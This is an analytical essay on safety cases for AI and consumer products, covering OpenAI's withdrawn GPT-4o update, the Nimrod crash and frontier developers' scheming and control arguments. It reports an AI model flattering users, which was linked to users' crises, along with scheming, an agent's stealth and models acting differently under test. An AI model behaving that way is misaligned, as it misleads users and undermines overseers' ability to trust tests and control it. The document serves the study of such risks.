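In *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) suggested that governments ask companies to also measure harm in the A/B tests they already run. Users would notice no difference, and the company would not have to reveal its algorithm or anyone's personal data. The proposal concerned terrorist and violent extremist material, but they thought it could work for any kind of harmful content.

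They distinguish endpoint metrics, such as searches for terrorist videos, from pathway metrics, such as time spent on milder hateful material. An endpoint is clearly relevant, but so few people reach it that a test may detect nothing. Many more people show pathway behaviour, but most will never go further. For the video app, an endpoint metric might be searches for suicide methods, and a pathway metric might be how often teenagers watch one self-harm video after another.

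Knott and colleagues propose checking a pathway metric against old logs with Cox regression, which medical researchers use to predict how soon an event will happen. If teenagers who watched more self-harm videos were later more likely to search for self-harm methods, the company would have some reason to treat the metric as a warning. This would not prove that the videos caused the searches, since distress might lead a teenager to do both.

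Their 2022 report adds a procedure in which company engineers and outside researchers would agree on the question and the method, then register the hypothesis publicly before running the study. Some of the outsiders would work inside the company, and the result would be published as a scientific paper. Registration stops a company from running 20 comparisons and publishing the flattering one. It also resembles writing a safety case's claim before looking at the evidence.

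By late 2022 the proposal had led to a planned pilot with the American and New Zealand governments, Twitter and Microsoft, but no finished study. Regulators haven't always required such evidence either. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* criticises the British code on illegal content for not requiring the largest and riskiest companies to include product-test results in every risk assessment.

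### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-documented example of live use correcting a release decision is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI says it checked the model in four ways. Automated tests covered its skills and its behaviour in conversation. Experienced model designers talked to it to see how it felt to use, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how they used it.

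The automated tests and the live test went well. OpenAI had tried several candidate versions on live users, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

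The doubts came from the designers, some of whom thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if people discussed it on Slack and left it out of the formal results, but they give different impressions of how clear the warning was.

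OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of release decisions.

OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the vague sense that something was wrong, and released the model. Users complained as soon as they had it. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

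### The release decision as a safety argument

OpenAI has not published a safety case for the update. Its account contains enough detail to reconstruct one, with the top claim that the new model was fit to replace the old one for ChatGPT's users:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that someone could have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves as OpenAI intends | Automated tests looked good | None of them measured sycophancy |
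| It doesn't endanger its users | It did well on safety tests | These mostly concerned users with bad intentions, not users at risk |
| Users are better off with it | People in the live test liked it | People may like flattery, and their ratings had also helped train the model |
| Experts found nothing seriously wrong | Hands-on testing | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

The doubt about user ratings is especially damaging because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, then treated users' approval as evidence that the training had gone well. A model that had learned to flatter users would pass this test because it flattered them. The invented video app example contains the same kind of mistake, since bad sessions were counted with the classifier that had let them through. In both cases the doubt is an undercutting defeater.

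A recorded defeater would have been most likely to stop the launch if it had been based on the testers' remark. Under the rule of Bloomfield and colleagues, the case would then have stayed open while OpenAI asked the testers what felt wrong and measured it.

This reconstruction benefits from hindsight, because it picks out the doubts that turned out to matter. The decision-makers could also have recorded the testers' doubt, accepted it as a residual risk because they could restore the old model within a day, and launched anyway. A dated entry would still have shown what the testers reported, which OpenAI and some of its employees now describe differently.

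### Harm that the rollback did not fix

Two days of use were enough to expose the most obvious flattery, but not to show that the version OpenAI restored was safe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the late-March version. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

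The same investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases involve more than one version and don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, but they show how slowly this kind of evidence accumulates. In March, company leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hundreds of millions of people were using the product, but OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

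OpenAI already had reason to distrust usage as a measure of welfare. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use causes harm. But if a new version makes people return more often, that alone isn't evidence that they are better off.

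After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough measure or testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models earlier, and publish known limitations with each update. In its first statement, it had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Some of these changes appear in later releases. In early live tests of GPT-5, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones, according to OpenAI system card figures listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. A safety case would need the remaining rate, which can't be worked out from a relative fall alone. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance. That same month, the head of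 ChatGPT set staff a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year, so there was still pressure to increase use.

### Predictions that use can prove wrong

In 2026 OpenAI described a method that comes much closer to what the fourth premise needs. Before releasing a model, the company takes users' conversations with earlier models, removes identifying information, and has the new model write the replies. It then counts how often each type of misbehaviour appears and uses those rates as predictions. After the release, it compares them with the rates in actual use. It tried this with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

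The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they could see any data from real use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that simulating deployment predicted rates much better than the alternatives for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. Because the simulation uses ordinary requests, the model classifies them as tests about as rarely as it does in real use, which matters if models behave differently when tested.

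Ordinary use of a consumer product can show within weeks whether this claim about it was right. The sample is large enough to be useful for fairly rare problems. If OpenAI divided the conversations equally among the four models it studied, each model would have about 325,000. A problem that never appeared in those conversations would then have a rate below about 1 in 108,000, which would just meet the invented chatbot's limit if the conversations were independent and the grading missed nothing.

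But the replayed conversations contain what users said to an older model. A new model might lead people to confide in it more, stay longer or come back every night, and replaying their old messages can't show that. OpenAI would have to follow the same users for months after the release and compare them with similar people who had kept the old model.

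## Whether writing a safety case makes a team more careful

Writing a safety case might make engineers more careful even if the company never learns from the product's use whether the case was right. This is the practice argument's fifth premise. Many people who write safety cases believe it, but some critics think the work makes people less careful because they are arguing for a conclusion they already want. Nobody appears to have measured carefulness directly. The evidence is mostly testimony, one well-documented disaster, and a few studies that counted the doubts safety case writers raised or asked them what they thought.

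### Arguing for safety and looking for danger

People often don't notice an assumption until they have to write it down. For example, once the engineers at the hypothetical video app write that their classifier's misses are independent, somebody may ask why they think so.

Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote *Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework for frontier AI, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Clymer reports understanding AI risks better because of them, especially the risk of behaviour too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Trying to rule out such behaviour led Clymer to think developers may need a varied group of models that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. This example of learning from the exercise comes from an advocate of safety cases, not from a team that finished one for a product.

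Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expects the opposite effect. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He thinks this bias would be worse at a company that would release the model anyway, because its staff would be under pressure to make the company look good. He wants companies to publish risk reports instead, which compile the evidence for and against danger and don't have to conclude that the model is safe.

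A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted that calling the document a risk report instead of a safety case would matter much, since people who won't mention extreme dangers in one probably won't mention them in the other. Greenblatt accepts that the pressure to play down concerns could remain strong.

Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, thinks researchers focus too much on futures in which companies are willing to adopt costly safety measures, and so give safety cases more attention than their chances of adoption justify. If he is right about the companies, Greenblatt's worst case, a document that can't affect the decision, will be common.

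Clymer and Greenblatt disagree less than they seem to. Clymer also prefers risk reports for now, because they take less work and are easier to win political support for. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that developers should try to write a safety case and have it criticised in the risk report. They could also both be right about how writing a safety case affects judgement, but for different people. A researcher who sketches one out of curiosity has little reason to protect its conclusion, unlike a product team a week before launch.

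### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot air duct, in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression.

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

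*The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the Nimrod safety case was written. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task. The project team didn't read BAE Systems' reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

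Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

The safety case had therefore listed the hazard that later killed the crew. Listing it did not make its writers careful, because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. A duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004, about four months before the safety case was finished, did not change their minds. The Assurance 2.0 rule, under which an open doubt leaves the whole case unsupported, might have drawn attention to H73, but the project team could have satisfied it with the same mistaken rating.

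### Paper safety

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how paper safety became part of military culture. None of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Across the armed forces, project teams routinely paid consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The consultants wrote at great length, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors then checked that everyone had followed the process.

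Similar complaints had arisen in the rail industry years before. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, a senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In 2008 Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, published a list of seven traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, whose authors explain away a known fault because a redesign would be too expensive or embarrassing. Another is a diagram so large and colourful that its readers become overconfident. Feakins and colleagues point out that Greenblatt's worry about frontier AI repeats a debate familiar to safety engineers.

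These accounts are good evidence that people can write a safety case without becoming careful, but they can't show how often this happens. Inquiries follow disasters, so investigators see the safety cases that failed and rarely hear about the times someone filling in a hazard log noticed a bad pipe. Haddon-Cave has seen some of the worst safety cases but still considers them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them but making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving front-line staff a major role.

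### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, thinks the method is flawed as well as its practitioners. In slides titled *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that people can always produce evidence that something is safe, whether or not it is. People trying to prove a system safe will look for evidence that confirms it and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour, which is known as confirmation bias. Leveson concludes that nobody should certify a system based on an argument for its safety.

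An unsafe model can easily get a convincing safety case without anyone lying. Suppose each test of such a model has a 30 percent chance of making it look safe. If a team runs ten independent tests, the chance that at least three make the model look safe is about 62 percent. A safety case that cites only those three will seem well supported unless the reviewer asks about the other seven.

The slides also overstate the Nimrod investigation's finding when they claim it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave lists seven factors that combined over three decades, including the original design, a history of fuel leaks, ageing aircraft and budget cuts. The people who wrote the safety case wasted the best chance to catch the danger.

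Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) says that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate British offshore oil in the 1990s, objects that Leveson gave no source and that North Sea data don't support the claim. He accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias, and says it is why British and Australian regulators challenge offshore safety cases so rigorously. He also argues that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

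Other engineers debated confirmation bias in *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a system safety mailing list. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the people who review civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. The question is fair, but he assumed that they don't. An engineer quoted in the thread thought the bias affected every kind of regulation. The engineer had worked on a rail project with 50 people over three years, and found the safety case a good way to keep track of the work as people came and went.

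Wilkinson's reply offers consumer companies little reassurance, because it depends on an expert regulator who reads and challenges the safety case. A playlist recommender has no such regulator. Even hospital safety cases, which concern patients, mostly go unchecked.

### What studies have measured

Wilkinson's main evidence is a review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2003. It found "good support" for the idea that the offshore safety case rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. Views on whether safety cases improved safety culture were mixed but generally positive. Some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost, and one or two reportedly found that the cost could make continued operation uneconomic.

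This is the most direct support for the fifth premise, but the review covered literature on perceived benefits, so it doesn't show whether companies became more careful or only felt they had.

Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, tried to measure benefits and costs on a real system. Four people wrote an assurance case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system, using only public documents about it. The finished case had 506 nodes, or separate boxes in the diagram, including 105 defeaters. The team sorted the defeaters by how well the documents dealt with them, and then three senior experts from CERN corrected the list:

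| How the public documents treated the doubt | Team's count | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Explained it and its answer precisely | 13 | 23 |
| Explained it, with a less obvious answer | 50 | 57 |
| Covered the risk without spelling it out | 24 | 14 |
| Did not explore it | 6 | 3 |
| Left a risk without an answer | 9 | 7 |
| Doubt not relevant | 3 | 1 |

The team had considered 102 of the doubts relevant, and CERN agreed about all of them. CERN's experts also identified six relevant doubts that the team had dismissed, missed or written as claims, so the team had found

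102 ÷ (102 + 6) = 94 percent

of the known total. The true share is probably lower, because a doubt that nobody thought of can't appear in the total.

Viger and colleagues put most weight on the ten doubts that remained unexplored or unanswered. CERN confirmed that these were relevant, but the study doesn't show that the collider's engineers had overlooked them. The engineers may have settled them in unpublished documents. When the researchers used the case to suggest measurements that could warn of trouble, CERN replied that it already tracked them. The exercise was therefore a weak test of whether writing a safety case makes insiders more careful, though it was a good test of whether outsiders can reconstruct the argument.

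The work took 91.9 workdays, which Viger and colleagues call negligible beside the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on its protection. That is about five months' work for one person, and about twice the 44 workdays spent on the outside test of JobStreet's job matching. It could easily exceed the whole safety budget for a recipe search. The authors were also unusually well qualified, as three of the four worked for a company that specialises in assurance cases. Nobody repeated the work with beginners or with another method.

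In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research the method themselves, call the evidence for its value poor. The main study of its effectiveness, which Rinehart led in 2017, used a literature review and interviews in which people reported on their own work. Stronger studies are hard to run because companies rarely share their safety cases and won't pay to assure the same system twice. The three researchers warn that their field risks "a crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence. They add that equally little is known about most other safety activities, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

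They also raise the possibility that the manual labour in a safety case, which researchers tend to treat as a weakness to automate away, helps engineers understand their system. This matters more now that language models can draft much of the text. If the labour does help, a company that has a model write its safety cases could get better documents without its engineers becoming more careful.

### Whether low stakes make it worse

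The Nimrod's authors took little care because they expected the answer to be "safe", and a team that looks after a harmless product has even better grounds to expect it. Suppose a team releases 50 changes a year, one of which is unsafe, and reviewers catch half of the unsafe ones. A careful safety case takes ten workdays and a filled-in template takes one. The template saves

50 × 9 = 450 workdays a year

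or about two people's full-time work, and leads to one rejection every two years. If the only penalty is a day's delay, the team will soon learn to use the template. It will also learn that its safety cases are nearly always right, which is true but has nothing to do with how well it wrote them.

Engineers trained this way could join a frontier developer able to write fluently and used to expecting approval. That would be worse than no practice, because reviewers might find it harder to spot flaws in their documents than in a beginner's.

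Low stakes could also help. Kelly's apologetic safety case is written by people who have a strong reason not to find faults, because the aircraft already exists and redesigning it would be very expensive. The makers of a playlist recommender can fix most faults within a day, and nobody's career depends on hiding them. A company might therefore write more honest safety cases for its playlist recommender than for its flagship model. No study compares how candidly people write at different stakes, so it's unclear whether low stakes help more than they hurt.

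A company could improve the incentives by having a separate group plant known flaws in some of the changes, though this is untested. If the group planted five a year, authors who relied on a template would learn that they had missed a flaw about five times a year, instead of hearing about a real mistake once every two years. Planting flaws might be dangerous in a frontier model, but it would take little effort in a test copy of a recommender.

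### An opposing author, a stopping point or a risk report

Feakins and colleagues note that Clymer's framework briefly suggests reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, so that someone argues that the system is dangerous. They object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, but the rejected idea was different. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind the people writing them to manage risk and not assume safety. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, keeps the old name and includes a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. Keeping the name is little evidence against having someone else write an opposing case.

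There is some evidence in favour of an independent reviewer. Leveson's slides describe a "non-advocate" assessment of an American missile defence system, in which analysts used STPA to look for ways it might launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months, though this is a single example from the inventor of the method. CERN's experts, who had not written the collider's safety case, also found problems that its authors had missed. QinetiQ is the counterexample, because its independence as an adviser was no use when it didn't read the reports.

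A stopping point is a result agreed in advance that blocks the release. Greenblatt thinks the bias is worse when a company will go ahead regardless of the safety case, and a stopping point would remove that condition. It could also increase the pressure to write a case that passes. A rule against signing off open catastrophic hazards would have stopped the Nimrod's safety case in 2004, if anyone had checked, but the later rating of "Tolerable" would have satisfied the rule. Such a rule works better if it depends on something the writers can't reclassify, such as a measured rate of bad sessions. British and Australian offshore operators must produce a safety case that satisfies a regulator, so such limits are workable, but nobody has isolated their effect on how carefully people write.

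The risk report Greenblatt proposes would list incidents, broken commitments and the dangers that the evidence can't rule out, and would include interviews with employees. Outside experts would review it and say whether the company's redactions hid anything important. He wants companies to practice by piloting such reports well before anyone has to rely on them.

Greenblatt also answers the objection that a risk report may favour release when evidence is scarce, because it can find no compelling evidence of danger even if the company can't show that release is safe. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects that emphasising safety cases would produce bad ones, and he doubts that a bad one would be enough to make anybody stop.

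The closest consumer equivalents of risk reports are the EU's risk assessments, which also don't have to argue that a product is safe. TikTok's and YouTube's still left out important measurements. Anthropic has begun to publish risk reports about its frontier models, and one critic of the first, which ran to 104 pages, complained that it left out some catastrophic risks without explaining why. A company can evidently avoid an awkward subject in a risk report as well as in a safety case.

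The experiment proposed for defeaters could also compare these remedies. Thirty teams would receive the same small app with the same hidden flaws. Ten would argue that it was safe, ten that it was dangerous, and ten would report the evidence without taking a side. Each team would then say whether it would release the app. At ten workdays per team, the writing would take 300 workdays, or less than a year and a half of one person's time. Companies could afford to assure an everyday app 30 times, though few would pay to do the same for an aircraft.

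## What carries over to frontier safety cases

The practice argument's sixth premise is that skills learned on everyday products carry over to safety cases for the most capable AI systems. Nobody appears to have tested this by training people on a recommender's safety case and then having them write or review one for a frontier system. The evidence is indirect. Frontier developers have published a few safety arguments, and outsiders have examined one closely enough to show what kinds of mistake such arguments contain.

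### Four ways to argue that a frontier model is safe

The framework that Joshua Clymer co-wrote gives a developer four ways to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe:

- The model can't cause one (inability).
- It could, but measures around it would prevent that (control).
- It could, but it reliably behaves well (trustworthiness).
- Credible AI advisers judge that it is safe (deference).

Habli and colleagues combine the four arguments in one GSN template. Its top claim is that a model's capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, the safety case's author argues either that the model can't cause such outcomes or that something reduces the risk, such as a safeguard, the model's own good behaviour or an AI adviser. The author must also define "unacceptable outcomes" and explain what makes an adviser credible.

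An inability argument starts with a list of the ways a model could cause a particular harm. For each one, the argument's author identifies an ability the model would need and chooses test tasks that a model with that ability would pass. Testers then try hard to get the model to pass. If it still fails, the author concludes that it lacks these abilities and so can't cause the harm. The template from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies this reasoning to cyberattacks.

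Everyday products rarely need such an argument, because their makers can usually point to the design. A playlist recommender can't explain how to make a weapon because it can only choose songs. A general-purpose model has no such limit, so its developer must infer what it can't do from the tasks it fails in testing.

The invented video app's case is closer to a control argument. Its ranking model could fill a feed with self-harm videos, and the classifier, the limit on repetition and the monitoring are there to prevent that. This may make the app better practice than it first seems, because inability arguments are getting harder to make. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and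 colleagues (2026) write that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth an OpenAI agent showed in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

A frontier control argument must also cover a model that might deliberately work against its safeguards. A ranking model doesn't do this deliberately, but training it for watch time can have a faintly similar effect, because the self-harm videos it can still show repeatedly are the ones the classifier misses.

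### What developers have promised and published

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI counts 12 companies with policies on catastrophic risk and describes those policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most of the policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare test results with them. The policies differ in what a company must do once a model crosses a threshold.

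The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. Such an argument would be a safety case, even if it isn't called one. But the recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them if other developers don't. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

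Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. It also promises that in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay unless it has a strong argument.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a "safety case" for a model that reaches a "critical capability level", at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said that an internal governance body would have to approve the case before general release. A model that reaches neither this level nor a lower "tracked" one counts as acceptable without a safety case, because it "should not possess the capabilities" needed for severe harm. This is an inability argument, and it depends entirely on the tests of the model's capabilities.

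OpenAI is also among the 12 companies. It and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, have reported that a training method cut the risk of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. Feakins and colleagues read this as an implicit argument about reducing risk. A safety case would also have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

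A list of open problems published by AISI researchers in 2025, which Feakins and colleagues summarise, includes basic questions such as what the top claim should be and which notation to use. A separate AISI report, according to Habli and colleagues, found three kinds of difficulty: fitting safety cases into a company's existing decisions, finding out what changing models can do, and choosing claims and judging confidence in them. Practice on everyday products could plausibly help a company fit safety cases into its decisions and choose its claims, but it would do little to reveal what a frontier model can do.

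### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

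*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed this case, spending about a day a week on it for three months. They found it clearly presented and unusually open about its weak points, but they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on release or had written it only as research. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use.

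The reviewers also looked for severe harm that had needed no exceptional stealth, and cited two accidents that involved no concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

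Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as a threshold for severe harm, so of the two, only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample. That case is enough to rebut a general claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, although Google DeepMind could reply that its own checks would have caught an update like CrowdStrike's.

The team had experience in system safety, AI governance and machine learning, but some members had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, with help from Robin Bloomfield, one of its inventors, and found important gaps in a frontier safety case. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the sixth premise, because the method is general and some of the people using it were beginners. But no similar group reviewed the same case without the method, and the team's background was in safety engineering, which is quite different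 from work on playlists.

A better test would be fairly easy to run, because the published review could serve as an answer key. Researchers could train one group on consumer safety cases, give another group no training, and count how many of the review's findings each group reached without having read the review.

### Claims, hazards and diagrams

Practice on consumer products would probably help more with some parts of a frontier safety case than with others:

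| Part | Would practice help? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Yes | Both kinds of case need defined terms, a stated context and a reason for the limit |
| Hazard list | Partly | The ways of searching carry over, but most of the hazards are different |
| Notation | A little | The diagrams are the same, and developers can hire people who know them |
| Defeater record | Yes | Many of the doubts have the same form |
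| Updating after a change | Yes | Everyday products change often, so a team gets many chances to practise |
| Statistical evidence | Partly | Counting works for safeguards but not for catastrophes |
| Independent review | Partly | Reviewers learn to find gaps, but judging frontier tests takes other expertise |

The review of Google DeepMind's case supports the first of these judgements. The case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the system included tools and long-term memory. Anyone who had written the video app's claim would have had to define a session, a teenager and a self-harm video.

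However, practice with consumer systems doesn't give a developer the authority to set a limit on harm. Google DeepMind has written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The video app's company also lacked this authority, and chose its limit of 1 session in 100,000 itself.

Consumer teams would bring useful habits to the search for hazards, such as tracing how a system could hurt someone even when every part works. The reviewers did this for Google DeepMind's model and found risks that fall between its categories, including plain mistakes and a person misusing a model that is also scheming. Experience with feeds and teenagers wouldn't suggest these particular hazards, but it would teach people to doubt that any list of hazards is complete, since the hypothetical chatbot's case already had to include "anything else".

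Some frontier safety cases also contain basic structural mistakes. AISI's template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, and Feakins and colleagues object that it omits the reasoning that should connect them. Someone who had practised by diagramming a few assurance arguments for a consumer product, such as a recipe app, might have noticed the omission. But this skill isn't scarce outside AI. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

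### Eighteen doubts about an invented robot company

Barrett and colleagues published a table of defeaters for another invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. It wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the parts of safety experts and decision-makers and drafted a safety case, reusing Google DeepMind's inability argument as one component. They recorded 18 defeaters:

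| What the doubt concerns | Number | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the model | 4 | 3 |
| The model's inability to do harm | 11 | 11 |
| The case as a whole | 3 | 3 |

The team resolved one doubt by replacing the part of the argument in question. The team rated six of the other doubts highly severe for at least part of the case. Barrett and colleagues warn that an open defeater, or unresolved doubt, means the case needs more evidence or argument, not that it will fail.

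At least eight of the 18 doubts would be familiar to someone who had reviewed the video app's case. A key term has no precise definition. The tests are narrow and less realistic than actual use, and the human results used for comparison are noisy. Two claims rely on the same kind of test, several safeguards could share a weakness, and the model in use may have tools and memory that the tested one lacked. Nobody derived the target of 1 in 10,000. Other doubts have no everyday equivalent, such as whether a model may use strategies no human would think of.

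This overlap is modest evidence for the sixth premise. It shows that the doubts are similar, but someone who spots a weakness shared by two video classifiers may still miss one shared by a set of frontier tests.

The doubts led the team to narrow the use of the agent, enlarge the system that the case covered, and decide whether to invest in further development rather than whether to deploy. RobotCorp is imaginary and the team had no evidence yet for its new safeguards, so nobody knows whether the revised case would have succeeded.

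RobotCorp also couldn't rely on Google DeepMind's argument as it stood. The argument depended on conditions inside Google and covered harms that the reviewers understood to exceed $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Barrett and colleagues want frontier developers to supply a safety case for the model as a component and to state the conditions under which the case holds, as suppliers do in the car and railway industries.

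Makers of ordinary chatbots need the same document, because many of them build on another company's model. They are in a similar position to the Norwegian marketplace that had no documentation for its recommender. If enough of them tried to write safety cases, they would have a reason to demand component cases from frontier developers. Practice on consumer products could then improve frontier safety cases even if nobody's skills carried over.

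### When the model changes, and who checks

A team that maintains a consumer product constantly has to decide whether a change invalidates its assurance case. Google DeepMind's rule is to reassess a model when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and when that could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. It compares each version with the last one it fully assessed. The video app needed a similar precaution because small nightly increases in risk can add up.

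At both companies, risk can increase because of changes made on purpose. The reviewers of the Gemini case say that situational awareness, and some of the abilities behind stealth, make a product more useful. Google DeepMind will therefore be working to create abilities that its safety case relies on the model not having. The video app's company wants longer sessions, which may harm users. The reviewers asked for a statement of what behaviour would make the case invalid, and a consumer team could practise writing one for every release.

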